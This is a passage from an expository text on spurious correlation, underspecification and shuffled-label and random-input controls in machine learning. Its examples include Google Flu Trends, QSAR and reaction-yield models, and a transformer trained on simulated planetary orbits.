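The model made accurate estimates for the 2007–2008 flu season, which the engineers had not used for fitting. It then missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and the engineers revised it that year. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and during the 2012–2013 season they reached more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had an average error about a third lower than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to less than half that of Google Flu Trends alone, so the searches did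 contain useful information.

Chance correlation probably contributed to these failures, but nobody can say how much. Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes may have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

### Fresh tests and reused tests

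A test set protects against chance correlation because its data played no part in choosing the feature. Once a researcher has chosen a single feature, M is effectively one. If that feature is noise, its correlation with 82 new outcomes will fall between −0.22 and 0.22 about 95% of the time, however many candidates the researcher tried earlier.

This protection holds only if the researcher sets the test cases aside before screening any features, and only if they are not near-copies of the training cases. Even then, a test cannot reveal a confounder that is present in both the training and test sets. The 2007–2008 season was a fair test of whether the 45 queries had matched earlier winters by luck, but it was another winter, so it could not show whether they were tracking flu or the time of year.

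The danger returns if a researcher tries K models on the same test set and reports the best, because K then takes the place of M in the formula. With 20 test cases, the best of 100 worthless models will typically have a correlation of about 0.54 between its predictions and the outcomes. The effect is much smaller in a large test set, and with 10,000 cases even the best of 1,000 worthless models would reach only about 0.03.

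Small test sets are common in drug research, where chemists fit QSAR models (quantitative structure–activity relationships) to predict a molecule's biological activity from descriptors of its structure. In *The Trouble with QSAR* (2008), Johnson, a researcher at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, complains that when a model predicts the held-out compounds badly, modellers sometimes test others until one predicts them well. The held-out compounds are then being used to choose the model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical data, warns of a similar problem when researchers use a finite test set to decide which models count as equally good.

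### Many models with the same accuracy

More data reduces the role of luck, but it may still leave many models that fit about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest example is a regression that uses five of 30 available features. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. He gives three such equations, which contain 14 different features, only one of which appears in more than one equation.

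The same thing happens with more flexible models. Breiman fitted a small neural network 100 times to simple data with three features, starting from different random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. With decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same accuracy.

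Correlated features are a common cause. Take two features, scaled to have the same variance as the outcome. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. When both are in a linear regression, the coefficient of the first is

$$b_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_2\, r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose two features correlate with the outcome at r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.7, and with each other at r₁₂ = 0.8. The second feature alone accounts for 49% of the variance, and adding the first raises this to 50%. The two models fit almost equally well, but only the larger one gives the first feature any weight. Its standardized coefficient there is about −0.17, even though its correlation with the outcome is positive.

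Kiralj and Ferreira (2010), in *Is your QSAR/QSPR descriptor real or trash?*, checked how often descriptors change sign in 50 published regressions, mostly QSAR models, with 227 descriptors in total. For each descriptor, they compared the sign of its simple correlation with the outcome to the sign of its coefficient in the full regression, and checked whether the signs held when they split the data. At least one sign changed for 58 descriptors, or 26%. Only 18 of the 50 models had no such descriptor. The sample was not random, since it included only models with published data, but there is no obvious reason why those would be the worst.

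Kiralj and Ferreira concluded that most of these models were questionable. That seems right where a sign depends on how someone splits the data. But a difference between a simple correlation and a regression coefficient need not be an error, because the coefficient describes a feature's association with the outcome when the other features stay fixed. In one of their own examples, a descriptor rises with the boiling point across 150 alkanes but falls within each of seven groups of alkanes that have the same atoms in different arrangements. Its regression coefficient was negative, which matches the trend within the groups and is probably the better description. Either way, a chemist who treats the sign as a fact about the mechanism needs a reason from outside the regression.

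Johnson argues that chemists can choose from an almost unlimited supply of descriptors and many fitting methods, so a typical QSAR data set allows many models with about the same accuracy. Each model is a hypothesis about the physics or biology. Some may express the same idea in different ways, while others offer different explanations of why a molecule is active. Chemists usually keep the model with the best score, and Johnson thinks QSAR models often fail on new compounds because this selects the wrong hypothesis. He sees designed experiments as the way to choose between the hypotheses.

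Predictions might also be poor because tiny changes to a molecule sometimes cause huge jumps in its activity, which any smooth model will miss. Johnson accepts that such jumps occur, but argues that they should spoil predictions for only a few compounds, whereas in his experience most predictions are poor. This inference is reasonable, though the article offers no data to support it. It also falls well short of establishing his claim that reliable prediction requires a basis in physical reality. Models that fit the data about equally well could fail on new compounds because they are all wrong, or because the data are too noisy for any model to succeed.

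Having many good models can be useful. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of good models, and that a large set is likely to include some simple enough for a person to read. When Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions under New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The team used the simpler model, and power engineers who read it helped them find problems in the data. Experts can criticise a readable model more easily, though it isn't necessarily closer to the mechanism.

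### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Two models that perform equally well on a test set can behave very differently after a distribution shift, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the original domain.

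Their clearest example is an epidemic. Let S be the number of people who can still catch a disease, I the number infected and N the whole population. A standard model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine that difference but not β or D separately. For example, a disease with a β of 1.3 per day and an infectious period of one day grows at 0.3 per day, and so does a disease with a β of 0.35 and an infectious period of 20 days. Their early case counts would look the same, but about 3% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first disease and about 58% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the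 same equations that they fitted, so this problem arose even though their model had the correct form. Epidemiologists address it with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in real data. In one experiment, they predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that geneticists sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. The team made 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants represented the clusters. All of them performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and a predictor's rank on the British data was only weakly correlated with its rank on the non-British data (rank correlation 0.135).

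Neural networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can perform almost equally well on a standard test but differ more on other kinds of images. Fifty image classifiers trained this way averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

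D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from confounding in the training data. If the most accurate possible predictor has to use a misleading feature because of confounding, every well-trained model will use it and fail in the same way. When the problem is underspecification, some of the models may be fine, but the usual test scores don't show which. Retraining a model several times and comparing the results can therefore reveal underspecification, but it can miss a confounder.

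### When the choice of model does not matter

People who only want predictions can use any of the models that fit about equally well, provided the models all give the same answer for the cases they care about. For example, a doctor does not need to know which of 50 networks models the right mechanism if all 50 give the same correct diagnosis.

For cases like those in the training data, mathematics gives some support to this reply. A model's expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the average squared distance between its predictions and the best possible prediction, E[Y | X]. Suppose that for two models, f and g, this distance is at most ε. Then

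$$E\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le 4\varepsilon$$

So two models that are both close to the limit set by the noise must nearly agree on most cases, but two that are well short of it may have the same error and still disagree a lot. The image classifiers fit this pattern loosely. Pairs of the networks with 75.9% accuracy disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs, while pairs from a group with 86.2% accuracy disagreed on 6%.

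The guarantee is only an average, and it weakens when a model must give a yes-or-no answer. If a loan applicant has almost even odds of repaying, a model loses hardly any accuracy by giving either answer. Models with nearly equal accuracy therefore disagree most near the decision boundary, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that this disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups. An applicant refused by one model might reasonably object that an equally accurate one would have approved the loan.

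The guarantee does not extend to a new domain either. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of the weaker networks disagreed on 51% of these images, up from 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Pairs of the stronger networks disagreed on 25%, up from 9%.

Users can run several models that fit about equally well on new cases and count how often any two disagree, without knowing the outcomes. A few models may be enough. In experiments described in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set gave almost the same estimate of disagreement as a collection of about two million. The models do have to differ in the ways that matter, including the data used to fit them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*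 found that models tended to be more accurate on cases where they agreed, so disagreement can help identify patients who need a doctor's judgement.

The number of models that fit about equally well is a poor measure of how much those models differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than changing the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more. Some networks also gave the same answer while apparently relying on different features, which is harmless for prediction but means that a shared answer does not establish a shared explanation.

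Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, accurate models fitted to the pneumonia records would probably all be wrong about asthmatics in the same way. Even when models agree, people still need to check the predictions against outcomes under the conditions in which the models will be used.

Models that usually agree may still give different predictions when someone intervenes. For example, if someone hosed the ground on a dry day, a forecast based on wet ground would differ from one based on today's rain.

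## Controls with shuffled outcomes and random inputs

The formulas for chance correlation assume independent features and a simple search, and real modelling procedures rarely meet either assumption. Analysts can instead measure how well their own procedure performs by chance. They shuffle the outcomes or replace the features with random numbers, which removes any real relation between the two, and then rerun the procedure. Both controls are simple to run, but analysts can easily read too much into the results.

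### Shuffling the outcomes

Outcome shuffling, which chemists call y-scrambling or y-randomization, has four steps:

1. Run the whole modelling procedure on the real data and record the score.
2. Randomly reassign the outcomes among the cases, leaving the features as they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again from the start, including any selection of features and tuning of settings, and record the new score.
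4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a shuffled score is at least as good as the real one.

If k of B shuffled scores are at least as good as the real score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the features and outcomes were unrelated, the real data would be one more random arrangement, and its score would rank this high with probability at most p. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

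Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a chemist has 50 compounds and 1,000 descriptors that are pure noise, and builds a model by adding the best remaining descriptor until it has three. The model will typically explain about half of the variance in the outcomes. If the chemist then shuffles the outcomes but keeps the same three descriptors, they will explain only about 6% on average, so the worthless model will look much better than chance. If the chemist instead repeats the search after each shuffle, the new models will also explain about half of the variance, which shows that the original result was no better than chance. In the crystal study, a fair test would have to repeat every round of the search after each shuffle, not only the last one.

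### Random descriptors

Rücker, Rücker and Meringer (2007), in *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR*, compared outcome shuffling with several variants. They studied linear regressions in which a program selects a few descriptors (input features) from a larger pool. They used real, shuffled or random outcomes, with either the real descriptors or random "pseudodescriptors". For each kind of random data, they recorded the average highest r² (the share of variance that the fitted model explains).

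The r² obtained by chance was lower with the real descriptors than with the random ones, because real descriptors correlate with one another, so there are effectively fewer to choose from. For example, suppose the 1,000 descriptors for the 50 compounds come in 100 groups of ten near-copies. The best three would typically explain about 37% of the variance in shuffled outcomes, while the best three of 1,000 independent random descriptors would explain about half.

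Rücker and colleagues recommend comparing a model with both benchmarks. A model that explained 45% of the variance in this example would beat the first but not the second. The first seems the fairer test of that pool, since it keeps the correlations among the real descriptors. The second is stricter, but outsiders can use it even when the whole pool is unpublished, because they need only the number of compounds, the number of descriptors in the pool and the number in the final model. Rücker and colleagues applied their test to several recently published equations, and some failed.

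In these experiments, every compound appears once and has its own random numbers, so a model based on them could not predict new compounds. In other data, the same components appear in many cases. A catalyst or a base, for instance, may take part in hundreds of the recorded chemical reactions. The analyst can then give each component a random code and use it wherever the component appears. With this version of the random-input control, a model can predict held-out cases very well.

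### What the controls rule out

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps | What the real model rules out by clearly winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outcomes | Every link between features and outcomes | The features and their correlations | That the score is due to luck and a flexible search |
| Random numbers for each case | All information in the features | The outcomes | The same, by a stricter standard |
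| Random code for each component | Information about what the components are like | The outcomes, and which cases share a component | That the score comes only from telling the components apart |

None of these controls detects a confounder. In the weather example, rain follows wet ground 55% of the time and dry ground 12% of the time. Shuffling tomorrow's weather among the days moves both figures to about 25%, so the real forecast easily beats the shuffled ones. It also beats a forecast that uses random numbers instead of the state of the ground. The forecast passes both controls, yet wetting the ground with a hose has no effect on rain. Shuffling destroys an association whether it came from a cause or a confounder, so the loss of accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

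If the confounder was recorded, and only then, an analyst can do better by shuffling outcomes among cases with the same value of the confounder. For example, the analyst could shuffle the next day's weather separately among rainy days and among dry days. The forecast from wet ground would then do about as well on the shuffled data as on the real data, because the chance of rain after a rainy day is 70% whether or not the ground is wet.

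Ordinary shuffling also assumes that the cases are interchangeable, which weekly flu figures are not. If Google's engineers had shuffled the weeks, searches for high school basketball would have predicted the real flu figures far better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole winters instead would have shown that the searches matched the wrong winter almost as well as the right one, which would have suggested that the match came from the season. This test has little power on its own, though, because four winters can be ordered in only 24 ways.

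Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser, of the University of California, San Francisco, recommend looking for confounders separately. In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018), they warn that algorithms readily exploit confounders and experimental artefacts. Keiser's 2019 slides, *the logic of exclusions*, list three checks: seeing whether the model makes scientific sense, fitting several models to find out whether a confounder drives the predictions, and removing the information that ought to matter. For the second check, an analyst who suspects that a photograph's background reveals the answer could fit another model to the background alone. Random inputs belong to the third check.

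### Two shuffling tests in drug research

Kore, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Development and experimental validation of a machine learning model*, fitted a random forest to 9,070 molecules to predict whether a molecule acts strongly against malaria parasites, using 1,024 yes–no codes that describe its structure. The model was 91.7% accurate on 3,024 held-out molecules. The researchers then shuffled the labels of the held-out molecules and compared them with the same trained model's predictions, and accuracy fell to 50.8%. They took this as confirmation that the model's success was not due to chance and that activity depends on the structural codes.

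The test was bound to give this result. About 47% of the held-out molecules were active, and the model's published scores imply that it predicted about 44% to be active. Two unrelated lists with these proportions would agree 50.4% of the time on average. A model that had memorized the held-out molecules and their labels would also have fallen to about 50%, and a worthless model would have scored about 50% both before and after the shuffling. A proper test would have shuffled the training labels and fitted a new forest each time.

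The model's 91.7% accuracy was too high to be luck, because random guessing on 3,024 molecules nearly always gives an accuracy within about two percentage points of 50%. It is less clear whether the model would be as accurate on molecules unlike those in the data. By the researchers' measure, only 12 of the held-out molecules were too unlike the training set for a reliable prediction. The researchers later bought and tested six molecules that were less like those in the training set and that the model had classed as active. Two showed some activity, but neither was close to the potency the study had used to define "active". Six molecules are too few to estimate accuracy, but the result is a reason not to expect 91.7% on new kinds of molecule.

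In *Multiclass Machine Learning-Based Discovery of Novel Scaffold Inhibitors Targeting ALK*, Haque, Jamal and colleagues (2026) used 1,489 compounds to build models that predict whether a compound has high, moderate or low activity in blocking ALK, a protein involved in some cancers. They then shuffled the training labels 100 times and fitted new models each time. The real models had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.94 for the high and low classes and about 0.75 for the moderate class. The models trained on shuffled labels had an average AUC between 0.38 and 0.51.

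This rules out chance as the main explanation. But 67% of the compounds belonged to the high class, so always guessing "high" would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 75–79% for the real models. One kind of shuffled model was right only 36% of the time, so using it as the baseline would greatly exaggerate the benefit of the features.

Haque and colleagues also concluded that their models capture "genuine and meaningful relationships" between structure and activity. The relationships are genuine in that they are not due to chance, but the shuffling test does not show what they mean. Chemists often make long series of similar compounds around a promising one, and members of a series tend to have similar activity. A model could predict activity well by recognising the series, and it would pass the test because the link between series and activity is real. Haque and colleagues divided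 their compounds randomly between training and test sets, so both sets could contain members of the same series.

Neither a shuffling test nor a random split shows how well the models predict compounds unlike any known ALK inhibitor, which is how the researchers presented their three final candidates. The study set a similarity of 0.5 to the training compounds as the minimum for a trustworthy prediction, but the candidates had a maximum similarity of only about 0.25, although the two figures may come from different similarity calculations.

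### Predicting the yield of a reaction

The best-known dispute over random inputs concerns a reaction that drug chemists use to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) tried to predict its yield, the percentage of the possible product that forms. A robot ran 4,608 reactions, including controls, using combinations of 15 aryl halides (starting materials), four ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium catalyst), three bases and 23 additives. The additives were mostly isoxazoles, small rings that can interfere with the reaction.

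The team described each reaction by 120 features calculated from the structures of its components, such as electric charges, orbital energies and vibrational frequencies. They fitted several kinds of model to a random 70% of the reactions and predicted the other 30%. A random forest did best, with a root-mean-square error of 7.8 percentage points of yield and an R² of 0.92. On held-out data, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. In a harder test, the team left eight additives out of the training data. The error rose to 11.3 points and R² fell to 0.83, but the team still took this as a sign that the features had captured the additives' effects well.

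According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Chuang read an early online version of the paper and within days found flaws in its graphs and tables. He and Keiser helped the original team correct minor bugs. Chuang then replaced the chemical features with random numbers, and the algorithm made nearly the same predictions. In *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"* (2018), Chuang and Keiser concluded that the experimental design could not distinguish a model based on chemistry from one based on random numbers, either on the random split or in the test on unseen additives.

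Chuang and Keiser also tried leaving out other groups of additives. The additives had been spread over three plates, and the original test had left out those on the third. When they left out the additives on the second plate, the model with chemical features had an error of 21.7 points and an R² of only 0.19.

Keiser told UCSF that the study had merely failed to prove that chemical features were involved, and he and Chuang did not argue that chemistry has no influence on yields. That is the right way to interpret a random-input control. If a model predicts as accurately from random codes as from the real features, its accuracy is not evidence that the features' meaning contributed, though it may have.

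### Why random codes predict well

The dataset has only 45 components, so each one appears in many reactions. Each additive, for example, was used in 180 reactions, one for every combination of halide, ligand and base. If a random 30% of the reactions go into the test set, the chance that all 180 for a given additive end up there is effectively zero. Nearly every test reaction is therefore a new combination of components that also appear in the training set, and a model can predict its outcome fairly well from how each component performed in other reactions.

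To predict yields from random inputs, the model only needs to tell the components apart. If each additive is assigned one random number, a decision tree can split the additives between any two neighbouring numbers. After enough splits, each additive has its own branch with its own average yield. Computed charges and orbital energies can serve as labels in the same way, whether or not they provide useful information about the chemistry.

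Random numbers fail as inputs when the additive is new. The new additive's number will fall between those of two additives that it would resemble only by chance, and the tree will predict yields similar to theirs. Chemical features could do better, because additives with similar charges may behave alike.

### The reply from the original team

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) accepted most of this explanation in *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling"*. They agreed that labels work well on random splits, and that such splits can show which algorithm is best but not which features are. They also agreed that their original test on unseen additives had not been ideal. Six of the eight additives gave roughly average yields, so a model that treated every new additive as average did almost as well as one that used chemical features.

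They shuffled the yields, found that the average R² fell to −0.01, and concluded that the model with chemical features contained meaningful information. The test rules out luck as the explanation for the model's accuracy, but Chuang and Keiser had not proposed that explanation. A model with random codes would pass the same test, because shuffling the yields also destroys the link between each code and its component's performance.

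Their reply about the second plate is more persuasive. Four of the additives are "reaction poisons" that severely reduce the yield, and all four happened to be on that plate. Leaving it out therefore left no poisons in the training set. The team swapped one poison on the plate for an ordinary additive, so that the training set contained one poison. With chemical features, R² rose from 0.19 to 0.64, compared with 0.19 for one-hot codes, which mark each component as present (1) or absent (0) in its own column.

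They then built 14 test sets by swapping one, two or three of the poisons in this way. In a further comparison, they changed only the description of the additive and kept the chemical features of the other components:

| Description of the additive | Average R² on unseen additives | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical features | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 | 0.15 |
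| One-hot codes | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The chemical features performed best, and Estrada and colleagues reported that the advantage over one-hot codes was statistically significant. However, the most useful comparison is probably with a model given no description of the additive. That model still scored 0.54 from the halide, ligand and base alone, and the additive's chemical features raised this by only 0.09. One-hot codes did worse than no description, presumably because a new additive has a 0 in every column, so the model treats it as "not one of the known poisons" and predicts too high a yield.

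The statistical comparison is also weaker than it looks. The 14 test sets are far from independent because they are variations on one plate and share most of their additives, and the team designed them after seeing where the models differed. In a second design, the team ranked the additives by yield and left out every fourth one from the middle of the ranking. The gap was much smaller on those four test sets, where R² averaged 0.69 for chemical features and 0.61 for one-hot codes. Both designs kept at least one poison in the training data, which a chemist could ensure only by already knowing which additives were poisons.

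Estrada and colleagues also checked which features mattered most. Chuang and Keiser had shown that the random forest's importance scores can favour some kinds of feature for reasons unrelated to chemistry. When Estrada's team used a version of the algorithm designed to avoid this bias, a calculated property of one carbon atom in the additive was still among the top five features. That property had earlier helped to suggest a side reaction, for which the team found laboratory evidence. The team conceded that, for the three bases and four ligands, it is hard to tell whether the model uses the features as chemical information or as labels.

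Olexandr Isayev, a chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the truth was probably somewhere in between. The figures support this view, since the chemical features helped with unseen additives, at least when the training data included a poison, but were not needed for the high accuracy that first drew attention to the model.

### The same reactions divided in two ways

Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, ran a better-controlled test on a different reaction. They changed only how they divided the reactions between the training and test sets, and kept the data, the algorithm and the size of each set fixed.

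The data covered 1,075 reactions, made up of every combination of 43 catalysts, five imines and five thiols. The product exists in two mirror-image forms, and the outcome was how strongly the catalyst favours one over the other, expressed as an energy difference. The researchers described the reactions in five ways. Three used chemical information about the space the molecules occupy and the forces around them. The fourth used random numbers for each component, and the fifth used one-hot codes.

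For the first division, they chose 384 reactions at random for training and used the other 691 for testing. For the second, they trained on the 384 reactions that combine 24 of the catalysts with 16 of the 25 pairs of imine and thiol. The test set again had 691 reactions, but now each contained something new:

- 304 had a new catalyst and a familiar pair.
- 216 had a familiar catalyst and a new pair.
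- 171 had both a new catalyst and a new pair.

With the random division, none of the three chemical descriptions was significantly more accurate than random numbers. With the second division, all three were significantly more accurate than both random numbers and one-hot codes. The best was average steric occupancy, which averages the space a molecule fills over the different shapes it can bend into. A researcher who used only the random division would have concluded that the three chemical descriptions were equally good.

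Random codes still gave some accurate predictions after the second division, because most test reactions shared at least one component with the training reactions. When the catalyst, imine and thiol were all new, predictions from random codes were completely inaccurate, while those from chemical features were better. These reactions give the clearest test, but there were few of them. If the 16 training pairs came from four imines and four thiols, as the number suggests, only 19 test reactions had three new components, and all 19 used the same imine and the same thiol.

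This experiment is the strongest evidence in the dispute about what random splits hide, because changing only the division of the data changed the ranking of the features. The evidence that chemical features carry over to new components is more limited. The significance tests compare errors on 691 reactions, but these reactions share the same few components and are not independent. The study also used only one division of the second kind. Zahrt and colleagues themselves advise repeating such a test with several divisions, in case one gives a good result by chance, and running the random-input controls each time.

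### Random projections and clusters of materials

The components of a solid material are its elements, and Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and kernelised leave one cluster out cross validation*, ran a similar control on them. They took prediction tasks from five published studies, including the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting and the ability of an alloy to form a glass. The usual features for such tasks combine known properties of the elements, such as their radii and melting points. As a control, the researchers gave each element a list of random numbers and averaged the lists according to the material's composition. If C is the list of each element's share of the material and R is the table of random numbers, the features are

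$$x = C\,R$$

This is called a random projection. On most of the tasks, random forests predicted about as well from random projections as from the engineered features. The clear exception was the band gap, the energy that an electron needs to move freely through a material. An earlier study with neural networks had found that engineered features helped little with more than 1,000 examples. Durdy and colleagues found that the benefit seemed to depend more on the task than on the amount of data. They suggest that engineered features may do well on band gaps because researchers often use band gaps as a benchmark when developing new features.

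With enough random numbers per element, a random projection approximately preserves the distances between compositions, so materials with similar compositions still get similar features. It does not encode chemical similarities between elements, such as the similarity between sodium and potassium. The result therefore shows that encoding these similarities made little difference on most tasks, not that composition was irrelevant.

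The main comparison used random splits, so the training data probably contained most of the elements and many materials closely related to each test material. Knowledge of how elements resemble one another should matter most when such related materials are missing. Researchers can test that case with leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, in which a program groups materials with similar features and the model predicts each group after training on the others. Durdy and colleagues found that random forests that did well on random splits often failed on left-out clusters.

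Some of those failures may have been due to a smaller training set rather than a new kind of material. The usual clustering method can produce clusters whose sizes differ by orders of magnitude, and leaving out a cluster with 90% of the materials leaves only 10% for training. Durdy and colleagues made the clusters more even by first transforming each feature value x to exp(−x²), and models then failed less often. They acknowledge that more even clusters do not necessarily make more sense to a chemist. The models could therefore have improved partly because the test was easier, since a cluster that splits a chemical family leaves the rest of that family in the training set.

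A chemist can also choose the group to leave out. Durdy and colleagues suggest removing all cuprates, a family of superconductors containing copper and oxygen, and checking whether a model can predict them from other materials. They also describe two models of superconductivity, one that relies on the number of d electrons (electrons in a particular type of orbital) and another on whether the material contains copper. They say it is a matter of perspective which feature is a proxy for the other. That is true as long as the two always occur together, but a test on materials with similar numbers of d electrons and no copper could distinguish them, at least as predictors.

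### Reactions with new components

Later work on reaction yields still finds that a model's results on familiar components are a poor guide to its results on new ones. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (2025), which covers the same type of reaction as the Ahneman study, reports that models often fail on new combinations of starting materials and conditions because company notebooks are noisy and inconsistent, while public data sets are fragmented and cover a narrow range of chemistry. The paper standardises and combines these sources to try to address the problem.

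In a University of Nottingham thesis, Haywood compared features from slow quantum calculations with features that can be computed quickly from a molecule's structure. In a preliminary test within a combinatorial data set, the same algorithm looked most promising whichever kind of feature it used. This fits Estrada's point that such tests are better for comparing algorithms than for comparing features.

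Another approach is to run a few experiments on the new components before trusting any predictions about them. *Applying Active Learning toward Building a Generalizable Model* (Souza, 2025) describes this for a nickel-catalysed reaction that joins two kinds of bromide. The researchers first build a general model of the reaction. An algorithm, working with a chemist, then picks the experiments that should improve the model most in the new area, with the aim of running as few as possible. Abigail Doyle, who led the Princeton side of the yield study, had told Chemistry World that choosing the training conditions in advance was an outstanding challenge. Active learning avoids having to choose them all in advance. A fair test of the final model has to use components that were not in the chosen experiments, because the model has already been trained on the others.

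## Experiments where the true law is known

Chemists do not know the exact mechanism that sets a reaction's yield, so they need indirect tests to judge whether a model has captured any of it. In a simulation, researchers choose the law themselves, so they can measure separately how accurately a model predicts and how well it recovers the mechanism. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa of Harvard says that models that do well on such tests would deserve more confidence on problems where nobody knows the truth.

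Planetary orbits suit this purpose because history supplies two very different ways to predict them. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. His ellipses predicted planets' positions very accurately. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides, cannonballs and flights to the moon, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

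### Two laws with the same orbit

A perfect forecast of one motion may not reveal the law behind it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1, in suitable units. Under gravity the inward acceleration is 1/r², and under a spring-like force it is r. Both equal 1 at this distance, so both laws produce the same motion, and no recording of it can distinguish them.

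An experimenter can distinguish the two laws by intervening. If the experimenter releases the object from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. By time 0.4, the predicted distances differ by about 0.14. With a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the experimenter would pick the right law about 75% of the time from a single reading, and about 98.5% of the time from the average of ten releases. With only further recordings of the circle, the chance of picking the right law would stay at 50%.

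A large, varied set of simulated orbits also contains enough information to rule out the spring-like force. Under that force, the star would be at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus, and planets at all distances would take the same time to go round. But a network trained only to predict positions might predict them without computing a force.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The masses of the stars varied tenfold. The simulation recorded the positions of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin was about 2 million kilometres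 wide and had its own code.

They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The model's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, predicting that a planet will stay where it is gives a squared error 99.8% smaller than predicting its average position. But the transformer's squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting no movement, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

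### Fine-tuning on forces

If the transformer already computed something equivalent to gravity, a few examples should be enough to teach it to output forces. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a new task. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The network only had to find the direction of the sun and how the pull changes with distance, yet its predictions were poor. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the most similar labelled cases, and it predicted the forces well.

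Next they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies, and ran a symbolic regression on each. Like SISSO, this method searches for a short formula that fits the data.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
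| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance. Their values stay between 0.54 and 1 for any masses, while the true force falls ninefold when the distance triples. The formula for galaxy 4 gives negative values at some distances.

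Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it missed Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if no short formula fits its predictions well, the search may return a different bad formula each time. The search recovered Newton's law from the control method's predictions in all five samples, so it does work when there is a law to find.

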